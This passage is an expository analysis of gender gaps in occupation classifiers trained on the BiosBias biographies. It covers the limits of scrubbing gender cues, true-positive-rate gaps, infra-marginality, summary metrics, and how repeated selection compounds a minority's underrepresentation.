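De-Arteaga and colleagues decided against deleting more words until the gender classifier did no better than chance. They had plotted how often each word in the dataset occurs against how strongly it correlates with gender, and too many words, including common ones, showed some correlation.

The more basic problem is that the same words are also evidence of occupation. "Midwife" suggests that a nurse is a woman, but it is also strong evidence that the person is a nurse. "Emergency" suggests that a nurse is a man, but it also helps distinguish a nurse from a poet. Deleting both words would make nurses of both genders harder to recognise, though perhaps not equally. If women's biographies use the deleted words more, for example, women's TPR would fall further than men's.

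To measure the downside of removing gender cues, Parasurama and Sedoc ranked words by how much they helped BigBird predict gender and removed more and more of them from the test résumés. They also trained a second model to predict which applicants the firms had called back, and ran it on the same shortened résumés.

| Telling words removed | AUROC for guessing gender |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
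| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

The screening model performed as well as before until the gender score fell to about 0.7. Below that it got worse, and it was useless by the time gender was almost impossible to guess. So some words can be deleted without hurting performance, but not enough to hide gender.

Even these figures probably overstate how well deletion removes gender cues. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier on the shortened résumés, so it still relied on words that had been deleted. A classifier trained on the shortened text might have learned to use other clues. Alexander and colleagues retrained theirs after removing the words most predictive of gender from the recommendation letters, such as "emotional" and "humanitarian", which they associate with letters about women. Accuracy fell by at most 5.5 per cent, and the score that weights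 both genders equally fell by at most 2.7 per cent.

### Using language models to remove gender

Unlike a word list, a language model can take context into account. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes a three-step procedure for application documents. The model first marks the applicant's name and every sign of the applicant's gender, then looks for anything it missed, and finally corrects the errors. Its instructions exclude references to other people, so "he" stays in the text if it refers to a colleague.

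The instructions also require the model to keep "nursing", "engineering" and "ballet", even though all three correlate with gender. This preserves evidence about what the applicant does, but the procedure is therefore not designed to remove residual gender information. A classifier could probably still predict gender from the resulting text better than chance.

Rewriting the whole text might blur subtler habits of wording. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys mention an earlier proposal to do this by translating the text into another language and back. But an experiment with German résumés suggests that a language model rewriting a biography can also introduce new differences. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching service and combined each with 40 names, half men's and half women's, keeping the qualifications the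 same. Models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family then wrote a résumé for every combination, 1,200 per model.

The researchers then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, such as changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater". Simple word-based classifiers could still reliably distinguish the résumés written for women's names from those written for men's. The models had used slightly different, formally neutral words for the same facts.

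The difference in wording here can only have come from the language models' response to the name, whereas in BiosBias it might come from the subject's career or writing style, or from the website. Anyone who uses a language model to rewrite biographies should therefore remove the name first. That may not be enough if the text still mentions a husband or Wellesley College, because the model could infer gender from those and adjust its wording in the same way.

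## When equal accuracy should be expected

Classifiers can guess gender correctly from a scrubbed biography about two times in three, so women's and men's texts differ. If they didn't, any occupation classifier would recognise women and men in the same occupation equally often, and the TPR gap would be zero. Differences between the texts can therefore produce a gap.

### From identical texts to equal rates

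The derivation comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues. Take surgeons as the occupation, and imagine a list of every scrubbed text that a given classifier would call "surgeon". The women's TPR is the probability that a woman surgeon's biography is on the list, and the men's TPR is the probability that a man surgeon's is:

TPR(woman, surgeon) = Σ P(*x* | woman, surgeon)

TPR(man, surgeon) = Σ P(*x* | man, surgeon)

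Each sum adds the probabilities of all the texts *x* on the list. If every text is as probable for a woman surgeon as for a man surgeon, the two sums are equal and the TPR gap is zero.

This works only if the scrubbed text is the classifier's sole input. If the classifier also receives the subject's gender, or if a developer sets a different cut-off for women, there are two lists instead of one and the sums can differ.

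The texts must also have the same distribution for women and men within the occupation. Each possible text must be equally likely for either gender, though no woman's biography has to match a man's. The condition applies to people as the dataset labels them, so it would fail if the collection program had filed more stray pages under women surgeons than under men surgeons, even if the real surgeons' biographies were alike. Even when the condition holds, the two rates in a finite test set will differ slightly by chance because the result is about probabilities.

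If the men's and women's biographies were identical, a classifier would have equal TPRs for both genders even if it were inaccurate or its training data were unbalanced or unfair. For example, the TPRs would be equal for a classifier trained only on men's biographies, or for one that labeled everyone a surgeon.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach the same result for yes-or-no predictions in general. They call it "label shift" when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, but people with the same outcome look alike whatever their group. Under label shift, any model that doesn't receive the group as an input has equal true positive rates across groups. The rates may differ if the model does receive the group, or under "presentation shift", where people with the same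 outcome look different from one group to the next.

The TPR gap can be zero even when women's and men's biographies differ. Women's biographies may mention husbands more often, for instance, but this doesn't affect the TPR if the classifier ignores the word "husband". Two differences can also have effects on the TPR that cancel out.

### Different jobs, different overall accuracy

As the earlier example of 100 women and 100 men showed, equal TPRs don't guarantee equal overall accuracy, because the mix of jobs matters too:

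accuracy(*g*) = Σ P(*y* | *g*) × TPR(*g*, *y*)

The sum runs over occupations *y*, and P(*y* | *g*) is the fraction of people of gender *g* in each one.

This effect could be considerable in BiosBias. Suppose that a classifier recognises 90 per cent of nurses and 65 per cent of surgeons, regardless of gender. These rates are invented, but they can be applied to the numbers of nurses and surgeons that Eshuijs and colleagues counted.

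| | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nurses | 17,236 | 1,735 |
| Nurses recognised (90%) | 15,512 | 1,562 |
| Surgeons | 1,972 | 11,301 |
| Surgeons recognised (65%) | 1,282 | 7,346 |
| Overall accuracy | 87.4% | 68.3% |

The classifier is 19 points more accurate for women although both TPR gaps are zero. Which gender has the higher accuracy depends only on which job is easier to classify. If the two jobs' TPRs were swapped, overall accuracy would be 67.6 per cent for women and 86.7 per cent for men.

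One remedy is to compare the genders on the same mix of jobs. If 59 per cent of each gender were nurses, as in the two groups combined, accuracy would be 79.7 per cent for both. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the data in this way, so that a chosen variable has the same distribution for both genders. If the reweighting removes the difference in accuracy, that variable explains it. Reporting the TPR for each occupation separately does much the same thing without requiring a choice of mix.

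The mix of jobs also affects how far a recruiter can trust a prediction. Suppose the classifier still recognises 65 per cent of surgeons and also mistakes 5 per cent of physicians for surgeons, again regardless of gender. The physicians in BiosBias are 19,579 women and 18,986 men. The classifier would identify 1,282 women surgeons but also mislabel 979 women physicians as surgeons, so only 57 per cent of the women it calls surgeons would be surgeons. For men the figure would be 89 per cent. A classifier could therefore avoid many mistakes by using a higher threshold for calling a woman a surgeon, and it can learn to do so if the text contains "she" or "he".

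### Why "she" counts as evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the exact size of this reluctance. For someone who must be either a surgeon or a physician, with biography *x* and gender *g*:

P(surgeon | *x*, *g*) / P(physician | *x*, *g*) = [P(*x* | surgeon, *g*) / P(*x* | physician, *g*)] × [P(surgeon | *g*) / P(physician | *g*)]

The first ratio on the right is the evidence in the text, meaning how much more typical the text is of surgeons than of physicians. The second is the prior odds, the number of surgeons divided by the number of physicians of the same gender. These odds are about 0.10 for women (1,972 to 19,579) and about 0.60 for men (11,301 to 18,986).

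To minimize errors, a classifier should predict "surgeon" when the product is above 1. A man's text must therefore be about 1.7 times as typical of surgeons as of physicians, and a woman's about 9.9 times, so the evidence must be roughly six times as strong for a woman.

Another illustration, this time with invented texts, shows what this does to the TPR. Suppose that surgeons and physicians have only three kinds of biography, and that women and men in the same occupation have them in the same proportions:

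| Kind of text | Surgeons | Physicians | Evidence for surgeon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearly surgical | 50% | 2% | 25 to 1 |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 6% | 5 to 1 |
| General medical | 20% | 92% | about 1 to 5 |

The classifier recognises surgeons of both genders from clearly surgical texts and of neither gender from general medical ones. It requires stronger evidence for women, so it recognises only the men from ambiguous texts. As a result, it recognises 80 per cent of men surgeons and 50 per cent of women surgeons, a TPR gap of minus 30 points, even though the two groups' biographies differ only in explicit gender cues.

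If the only aim is to make few mistakes, the classifier should answer "physician" for women and "surgeon" for men when the text is ambiguous. With the dataset's counts, about 592 women surgeons and 1,175 women physicians would have ambiguous texts, so "physician" would be right two times out of three. Among men, the ambiguous texts would belong to about 3,390 surgeons and 1,139 physicians, so "surgeon" would be right three times out of four. The classifier can learn this policy without anyone programming it to treat women differently, because training gives "she" whatever weight helps to predict the occupation. In a model that adds up a weight for each word, the weights work on a logarithmic scale, so the sixfold difference between men's and women's odds of being a surgeon rather than a physician amounts to about 1.8, which "she", "her" and the first name would share.

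Women surgeons lose from this, while women physicians gain, because the classifier correctly identifies 98 per cent of them but only 92 per cent of men physicians. Pfohl and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulated data. Giving a model group membership as an input usually improved its predictions overall, but often raised the true positive rate while lowering accuracy on negative cases, or the reverse.

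An occupation can also have a gap without being mostly male or mostly female. Women are 51 per cent of physicians in BiosBias, but physicians have a gap of plus 6 points because the occupation they most resemble in this example is mostly male.

### What scrubbing leaves of the effect

A classifier trained on scrubbed texts cannot use the word "she". If women's and men's scrubbed texts did not differ within each occupation, it would have to treat both genders alike. In the example with three kinds of text, it would use the combined prior odds of 0.34, label every ambiguous text "surgeon", and recognise 80 per cent of surgeons of each gender.

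But scrubbed texts do contain residual gender information, and a classifier can use it without ever identifying anyone's gender. Its best estimate for a text is an average:

P(surgeon | *x*) = P(surgeon | *x*, woman) × P(woman | *x*) + P(surgeon | *x*, man) × P(man | *x*)

The more the text suggests a woman, the closer the estimate comes to the one for women. Scrubbing would achieve nothing if the text still gave gender away completely, because, as Pfohl and colleagues point out, a model without access to the group would then behave just like a model that has it.

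The gender classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues was right 68 per cent of the time, which suggests a much weaker effect. As a rough illustration, suppose that in both occupations 68 per cent of women's texts and 32 per cent of men's contain a feminine cue, and the rest contain a masculine one. The prior odds of surgeon are then 0.26 for texts with the feminine cue and 0.43 for the others. People whose texts contain the feminine cue need evidence 1.7 times as strong to reach the same odds, down from about six times.

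That would not change any predictions for the ambiguous texts, because evidence of 5 to 1 exceeds both thresholds. It would matter for texts with evidence between about 2.3 and 3.9 to 1. Among surgeons with such texts, the classifier would recognise 32 per cent of the women and 68 per cent of the men. So the cue affects fewer people, including some men whose biographies contain the feminine cue. Real cues vary in strength, and a word like "husband" is much closer in strength to "she" than a 68 per cent average implies.

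De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that a classifier may use gender to tell apart jobs that are otherwise similar but have very different shares of women, and they too give physician and surgeon as an example. Finding out whether a particular classifier does this requires experiments that change the cues or the training data.

### Different specialisms in the same occupation

A gap in accuracy can also arise when the classifier doesn't use gender. "Surgeon" covers people who do different work, and some are easier to recognise than others. One surgeon's biography may list only operations, while another's may focus on consultations and long-term care and read much like a physician's.

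Suppose, again as an illustration, that the classifier recognises 80 per cent of the first kind of surgeon and 50 per cent of the second, whatever their gender. Four fifths of the men but only two fifths of the women are of the first kind. The TPRs are:

men: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

women: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%

The gap is minus 12 points, although a woman and a man with the same specialism have the same chance of being classified correctly. The arithmetic is similar to that for nurses and surgeons, but here women and men differ in their mix of specialisms within a single label, so comparing TPRs can't remove the effect. A researcher who knew each surgeon's specialism would find no gap between women and men within it, but BiosBias doesn't record specialisms. The problem may be worse for the merged group of professors.

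With two kinds of surgeon, the gap is the difference between the genders' shares of the first kind multiplied by the difference between the two recognition rates. Here that is minus 40 points times 30 points, or minus 12 points. With the same recognition rates, a gap of minus 20 points would require the shares to differ by 67 points, which seems a lot for one occupation. Specialisation can therefore explain moderate gaps fairly easily, but it can explain a large one only if the genders have very different careers or the classifier nearly always misses one kind of surgeon.

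Differences in how people describe themselves have the same effect. If women surgeons write less about their operations than men who do the same work, the classifier will miss more of the women.

The check for residual gender information cannot distinguish this situation from the use of gender cues. Someone who guessed "man" for the first kind of surgeon and "woman" for the second would be right 70 per cent of the time in a balanced sample. Real gender classifiers achieve close to that accuracy on scrubbed biographies, but in this example it comes entirely from the specialism.

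More data would not necessarily close the gap. Pfohl and colleagues find that models that make the best possible use of their inputs should often perform differently across groups, even when the data are plentiful and representative.

### Infra-marginality

Economists call the problem behind the specialisation example infra-marginality, and it first attracted attention in studies of discrimination by people. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain it with police searches. In their example, white drivers are of two easily distinguished types, with either a 1 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband. For black drivers the chances are 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 per cent, so they find contraband in 75 per cent of searches of white drivers and 50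 per cent of searches of black drivers. The officers apply the same rule to everyone, but the difference in these rates makes it look as if they search black drivers on weaker evidence.

The margin is the cut-off, here 10 per cent, and discrimination in this sense means using different cut-offs for different groups. Success rates and error rates depend on everybody, including people far from the cut-off, so they can differ between groups even when the cut-off is the same. They can also hide a lower cut-off for one group. Simoiu and colleagues developed a method that estimates the cut-offs directly, applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that comparing success rates gave misleading results. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which studies LinkedIn, makes the same point about an imaginary employer. The average performance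 of the people hired from each group depends on both the employer's standard and the candidates' qualifications, which an auditor often cannot observe.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, extend the criticism to algorithms. One of their examples is screening for diabetes, which is more common among Asian Americans than among white Americans. If doctors screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 per cent, they screen 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, the rates are 79 and 67 per cent, so the false positive rates differ. Doctors could screen 75 per cent of each group by using cut-offs of 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for white Americans, but they would then miss some Asian Americans at higher risk and test some white Americans for little reason. Corbett-Davies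 and colleagues prove that, for almost all combinations of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient has unequal screening rates and unequal false positive rates. The theorem doesn't cover the TPR, but they include it, under the name "recall", in the family of measures they criticise.

A bad model can also have equal error rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) predicted which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be rearrested for violent crimes. The predictions ranked black and white defendants about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They then blurred black defendants' risk scores. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUROC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

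The criticism implies that the 12-point gap among surgeons in BiosBias doesn't show that the classifier applied a higher standard to women. I think this is right, but it is less clear what counts as the same standard when the classifier has access to gender.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that applying the same standard means making the same decision for people with the same probability of the outcome, and that gender can legitimately contribute to that probability. In Broward County, women with a risk score of seven, calculated without regard to gender, reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so ignoring gender made women appear more dangerous than they were. By that reasoning, a classifier should count "she" as evidence against "surgeon", because a woman whose biography could fit either a surgeon or a physician is more likely to be a physician. De-Arteaga and colleagues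 start from the intuition that a man and a woman with identical biographies should get the same answer, which conflicts with the first standard whenever gender helps predict the outcome.

The intuition about identical biographies seems more appropriate for recruiting. A lower risk estimate benefits the woman it describes, but a lower estimated probability of being a surgeon makes a woman surgeon harder to find because of the jobs other women hold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves accept that the legal, political and social benefits of ignoring gender can outweigh the loss of accuracy. The law also sometimes forbids using a trait even if it would help. Simoiu and colleagues note that US police generally may not use race to decide whom to search, even if it would make searches more efficient.

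Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, suggest when to use group criteria and when to use a measure of infra-marginality. Their measure is the fraction of people whose decision differs from the one a single cut-off on their true probability would give. More accurate classifiers tend to score better on it, while forcing a classifier to satisfy group criteria tends to worsen the score. But the measure requires the true probabilities, from data that represent the people in question. Biswas and colleagues regard group criteria as more relevant where, for example, the law defines the groups that need protection. BiosBias avoids the common problem of missing labels because it records an occupation for everyone, but nobody knows the true probability that a given text describes a surgeon, and the dataset doesn't represent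 the workforce.

### A gap can harm people whatever its cause

Infra-marginality is an objection to treating a gap in accuracy as proof of discrimination, but the gap can still be harmful. A surgeon who is left out of a recruiter's search loses the same opportunity whether the classifier relied on "she" or on her specialism.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove a simple theorem about the consequences. If women are a minority in an occupation and have a lower TPR than men, they will be an even smaller minority among the people the classifier correctly recognises. The proof is one line of Bayes' theorem:

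share of women among those recognised = share of women × women's TPR / TPR for everyone

If women's TPR is below the average for the occupation, their share of the people recognised is lower than their share of the occupation, whatever the reason the TPRs differ. Women are 14.9 per cent of surgeons in the counts used here. With the TPRs from the specialisation example, 62 per cent for women and 74 per cent for men, women would be 12.8 per cent of the surgeons recognised, even though that classifier did not use gender.

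The loss grows if people pass through such systems repeatedly. After five rounds at the same two rates, each selecting only from people recognised in the previous round, the women's share would fall to 6.7 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which the gap also widened as the minority shrank, and the imbalance kept growing. This model is pessimistic, since few recruiters would consider only people an earlier classifier had recognised, but it shows that a moderate gap can matter more over a series of decisions than in a single one.

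The critics also accept that group differences can have unjust origins. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that differences in reoffending are a product of past discrimination and that policymakers may try to reduce them, but they reject calling an algorithm unfair because it describes such differences accurately. Pfohl and colleagues, who are just as sceptical of simple comparisons between groups, add that fairness depends on what happens when people use a model, and that even an accurate model can make disparities worse. *Social Norm Bias* (2021), a study of occupation classifiers, sets a stricter standard. It assumes that a fair classifier's predictions should have no association even with inferred gender norms, because career prospects shouldn't depend on gender.

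The most accurate classifier isn't always the most useful one. In the diabetes example, if early treatment is worth 50 times the cost of a test, doctors should test anyone with a 2 per cent risk. An occupation classifier that maximises accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. In the earlier example, women with ambiguous texts have a one-in-three chance of being surgeons, so answering "surgeon" would be better if missing a surgeon were more than about twice as bad as missing a physician. A recruiter filling a surgical post might well think it is. But the change would correctly label 592 more women surgeons while mislabelling 1,175 women physicians, who would then be missing from searches for physicians.

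The cause still matters when choosing a remedy. If the classifier penalises "she", removing that word or changing the training data may help. If it is bad at recognising one kind of surgeon, more examples of that kind would help both genders. In the specialisation example, the classifier misses about 592 women and 1,130 men of the less recognisable kind.

### If no occupation were gendered

If every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the two genders would hold the same mix of jobs. The gap in overall accuracy would then be the average of the TPR gaps, weighted by occupation size, and the 19-point difference in the nurse and surgeon example would disappear.

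The prior odds of surgeon against physician would also be the same for women and men, so "she" on its own would no longer be evidence for either occupation. In the example with three kinds of text, a classifier with access to "she" and "he" would recognise surgeons of both genders equally often. The numbers of women and men needn't be equal, as long as the share of women is the same, even if only 30 per cent, in all the occupations that a classifier might confuse. This is why having equal numbers of women and men among physicians alone did not prevent a gap.

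The classifier learns base rates from its training data, while the mix of jobs in the test data affects its score. Balancing only the test set would therefore leave the classifier as unlikely as before to label a woman a surgeon.

Men's and women's biographies can still differ when an occupation has equal numbers of each. Knowing someone's gender could also still be useful, because the same word can be stronger evidence of an occupation in one gender's biographies than in the other's. If men mentioned children mainly when they taught them, while women also mentioned their own, "children" would point more strongly to "teacher" in a man's biography. If half of all surgeons were women but each gender's specialisms stayed as they were in the example, the classifier would still recognise 74 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women.

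## Measuring the gap in each occupation

To measure a gap like this, a researcher sorts the 99,335 test biographies into 56 groups, one for each gender in each of the 28 occupations, and works out the TPR for each group. The gap for occupation *y* is:

Gap(*y*) = TPR(woman, *y*) − TPR(man, *y*)

The simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained correctly identified 54.5 per cent of the women surgeons and 71 per cent of the men, so the gap for surgeons was minus 16.5 percentage points. This calculation uses only surgeons' biographies. If the classifier mistakes a physician for a surgeon, the physicians' true positive rate falls and the surgeons' figures stay the same.

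### Reducing 28 gaps to one number

Twenty-eight gaps per classifier are awkward to compare, and a plain average is a poor substitute because gaps in opposite directions cancel. If women are 20 points ahead among nurses and 20 points behind among surgeons, the average is zero. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, therefore squared the gaps before averaging them and took the square root at the end. The result is the root mean square, or RMS, gap:

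RMS gap = √[(1/28) × Σ Gap(*y*)²]

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, which Romanov and colleagues wanted because they cared more about reducing those. Two occupations with gaps of 10 points each have an RMS gap of 10, while gaps of 0 and 20 points give an RMS gap of 14.

They also reported the largest single gap and the average TPR, which counts every occupation equally so that professors don't dominate it. For an ordinary word-based classifier, averaged over four training runs, Romanov and colleagues found:

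| | With explicit gender cues | Scrubbed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average TPR | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| RMS gap | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Largest gap | 51.1 points | 38.5 points |

One occupation strongly affects these RMS figures. The largest gap accounts for roughly 31 per cent of the sum of squares with the cues and 43 per cent without them. Closing only that gap would lower the RMS gap from 17.3 to about 14.4 points with the cues, and from 11.1 to about 8.4 without them. The occupation could be a small one, because the RMS gives every occupation equal weight, whether it has few biographies, like rapper, or many, like professor.

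The RMS gap also discards the direction of each gap. A classifier that favoured women among surgeons and men among nurses would score the same as one that did the reverse. The gap correlation puts direction back in by comparing each occupation's gap with its share of women, *s*(*y*):

*r* = Σ (*s*(*y*) − mean *s*)(Gap(*y*) − mean gap) / √[Σ (*s*(*y*) − mean *s*)² × Σ (Gap(*y*) − mean gap)²]

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the gap tends to move in women's favour as the share of women rises. However, the formula subtracts the average gap and divides by the spread of the gaps, so it removes any information about how large they are. Three invented classifiers show the consequences:

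| Share of women in the occupation | Gap, classifier A | Gap, classifier B | Gap, classifier C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | −20 | −1 | +5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +25 |
| 90% | +20 | +1 | +45 |
| Gap correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMS gap | 16.3 | 0.8 | 29.9 |

Classifier B's gaps are negligible, yet its correlation is as high as A's. Classifier C recognises women more reliably in every occupation, even the one where they are scarce, so it would make that occupation look less male than it is. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat a positive correlation as equivalent to the scarcer gender having the lower TPR. This equivalence fails for Classifier C, whose correlation is positive, so readers need the individual gaps, which De-Arteaga and colleagues plot, as well as the correlation.

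The choice of summary measure can also change how large the gap appears and whether a method appears to reduce it. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on a reduced copy of BiosBias. The model predicted the correct occupation for 76.4 per cent of the women and 69.2 per cent of the men. The paper reports a single TPR gap of 6.05 points but an RMS gap of 28.5, presumably because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the first figure. One method for reducing bias, listed as DDP, lowered the single gap to 5.72 but raised the RMS gap to 30.4.

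### The 2019 experiment

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained six occupation classifiers. They used three methods to turn the biographies into numbers, and trained two classifiers with each method, one on text with explicit gender cues and one on text with those cues removed.

The first method is bag-of-words, which records only which vocabulary words appear in a biography. For each occupation, a logistic regression adds up the weights of those words to estimate whether the biography belongs to that occupation or to any other. The occupation with the highest score becomes the prediction. A penalty on large weights reduces the model's reliance on a few words that happened to be useful in the training data.

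The second method replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts. The vectors came from fastText, a published collection built from a different part of Common Crawl. The method averages the vectors of all the distinct words in a biography and uses the result as input to the same kind of logistic regression. This lets a classifier make some use of a word that was rare in its training biographies if the word's vector resembles those of more familiar words. The vectors may also bring in associations between gender and occupation from text outside BiosBias.

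The third method, a recurrent neural network, starts from the same vectors but processes the words in order, once forwards and once backwards. Each word *t* then has a new list of numbers, *h*(*t*), that depends on the words around it. The network gives the word a score, *u*(*t*), and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

*u*(*t*) = *v* · tanh(*W h*(*t*) + *b*)

*a*(*t*) = exp(*u*(*t*)) / Σ exp(*u*(*k*))

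Here *W*, *b* and *v* are numbers that the network learns in training, and the sum runs over all the words *k* in the biography. The network represents the biography as the sum of *a*(*t*) × *h*(*t*), and a final layer turns that sum into a probability for each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of part of Bill Gates's Wikipedia biography, which mentions that he was Microsoft's chief software architect. The network gave "software" and "architect" very large weights and predicted "software engineer".

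All six classifiers had gaps that tended to follow the gender make-up of the occupations:

| Text representation | Gap correlation with cues | Gap correlation, scrubbed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bag-of-words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Squaring a correlation gives the fraction of the variation that a straight line accounts for. The share of women accounts for 67 to 74 per cent of the variation in gaps between occupations with the cues left in, and 50 to 55 per cent after scrubbing. The three methods process text quite differently but produce nearly the same figures, which suggests that the pattern comes more from the biographies than from any particular kind of model.

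Scrubbing made the gaps much smaller, but they kept most of their correlation with the share of women in each occupation. The bag-of-words correlation fell by only 13 per cent, whereas the RMS gap that Romanov and colleagues measured with a similar classifier fell by 36 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues still found very large gaps for some occupations, though.

Overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the average TPR in the Romanov experiment dropped by only 0.3 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues present this as a case where removing a sensitive attribute makes a classifier fairer with little loss of accuracy, unlike other examples in the literature. A small loss makes sense if most biographies contain enough evidence of the occupation without "she" or "he", so that these cues change the prediction only for ambiguous biographies.

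### How a gap shrinks a minority

By the theorem of De-Arteaga and colleagues, a minority with the lower TPR makes up an even smaller share of the people the classifier recognises. This compounding is easiest to measure as the number of women per man, with *s* for women's share of the occupation:

women recognised / men recognised = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [TPR(woman) / TPR(man)]

The first ratio on the right is the number of women per man in the occupation. The classifier in effect multiplies it by the second ratio, which compares the two TPRs.

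A lower TPR for women reduces their share of the people the classifier recognises, whether or not they are a minority in the occupation. The theorem requires them to be a minority because that is when the reduction makes an imbalance worse. In nursing, where women are the large majority, a lower TPR for women would make the group of recognised nurses more balanced than the profession. The theorem also applies to men wherever they are the minority.

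Women are 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test biographies, or 146 of every 1,000. The bag-of-words classifier has a TPR of 54.5 per cent for female surgeons and 71 per cent for male surgeons, so it recognises about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women therefore make up 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it recognises and 21 per cent of those it misses. The ratio of the two TPRs is 0.77, so the number of women per man is 23 per cent lower among the recognised surgeons than among all surgeons in the test biographies.

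The theorem covers only correct predictions, but a recruiter's search for surgeons would also return some people who are not surgeons. Suppose, as before, that the classifier mistakes 5 per cent of physicians of each gender for surgeons. With the dataset's counts and the TPRs above, women would be 18.6 per cent of the people it labels surgeons, which is more than their share of the occupation. A search result can therefore look balanced while the classifier misses a disproportionate number of women surgeons. If the classifier instead mistook 2 per cent of women physicians and 8 per cent of men physicians for surgeons, women would be 13.3 per cent. The correct predictions matter more for filling a surgical post, because a recruiter will presumably discard the physicians.

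### Ten rounds of selection

In the ten-round simulation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the widening gap comes from a straight line. They fitted it to the recurrent network's results, and it predicts the gap from a gender's share of an occupation:

predicted gap = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × share

Each round of the simulation starts with a pool of people in one occupation. The line gives the gap for the current share of women, and the theorem's formula then gives the share of women among those the classifier labels correctly. Those people become the next round's pool. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the result to the "leaky pipeline", in which an underrepresented group becomes scarcer over time.

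A gap doesn't determine the next share, because different pairs of TPRs can have the same difference. A gap of minus 20 points could mean a TPR of 60 per cent for women and 80 per cent for men, or 70 per cent for women and 90 per cent for men. If women start at 30 per cent of the pool, they fall to 24.3 per cent with the first pair and 25 per cent with the second. De-Arteaga and colleagues show this uncertainty as a band around each curve. The update formula in their paper adds the gap where their definition requires subtracting it, which would make the minority grow. This is probably a misprint, since their curves show the imbalance getting worse.

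The assumption that nobody new joins the pool greatly affects the result. If the pool starts with 1,000 surgeons and the TPRs stay at 54.5 per cent for women and 71 per cent for men, about 28 men and an average of 0.3 women remain after ten rounds. Women's share has fallen to 1.2 per cent, but 97 per cent of the men have gone too. If newcomers, 14.6 per cent of them women, instead make up half of each new pool, women's share settles at about 12 per cent. The classifier still lowers that share in every round, but the newcomers bring it back up.

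The simulation also depends on new errors in each round. A classifier that recognises someone from a biography will recognise her again from the same biography, so a second run would lose nobody else. Losses build up only if people meet different classifiers or their biographies change, and the new errors fall on people who were recognised before. That could happen when someone applies to several employers with separate systems. It is less likely if all the systems make similar mistakes. The same women would then be missing from every search, and women's share of those recognised would stay near its first-round level.

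Another problem is that the fitted line compares 28 occupations at one moment, but the simulation treats it as the path that a single occupation would follow. If women fell to 5 per cent of surgeons, the simulation would give surgery the gap typical of other occupations with 5 per cent women. But a gap also depends on which occupations a classifier confuses with surgery, and on how women and men in surgery describe their work. A drop in the number of women surgeons would also make a classifier worse at recognising them only if its developers retrained it on the smaller pool. De-Arteaga and colleagues imagine this kind of retraining, with one classifier's predictions shaping the data for the next.

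The model therefore illustrates how small losses can multiply. It would be a poor forecast of any labour market because it leaves out training, retirement and pay, passes every opportunity through the classifier, and does not define how long a round lasts.

Dwork and Ilvento had shown that classifiers that each satisfy a fairness criterion can violate it when used in sequence. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that unfairness, by contrast, persists in a sequence. This depends on whether the gaps favour the same gender. If one classifier multiplies the number of women per man by 0.77 and the next favours women by the inverse ratio, the two cancel out. The gap correlations make such cancelling unlikely for classifiers trained on text like this, since the gaps of all six tended to favour the majority gender in each occupation.

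### When compounding is a wrong

The theorem is arithmetic and doesn't show that a falling share of women is unjust. The moral case rests on Hellman's idea of a duty not to compound earlier wrongs. In one of Hellman's examples, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to die during the policy, so the higher price accurately reflects her risk. The insurer had no part in the abuse, but its pricing adds financial harm to the harm she has already suffered.

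Hellman's definition requires that an action make a victim's situation worse. It also requires, as Eidelson (2021) explains in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, that the person acting take the victim's mistreatment, or its effects, as a reason for the action. Suppose an entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new shop adds to the harm of the robbery, but the entrepreneur compounds the wrong only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting weakness was a reason for opening there.

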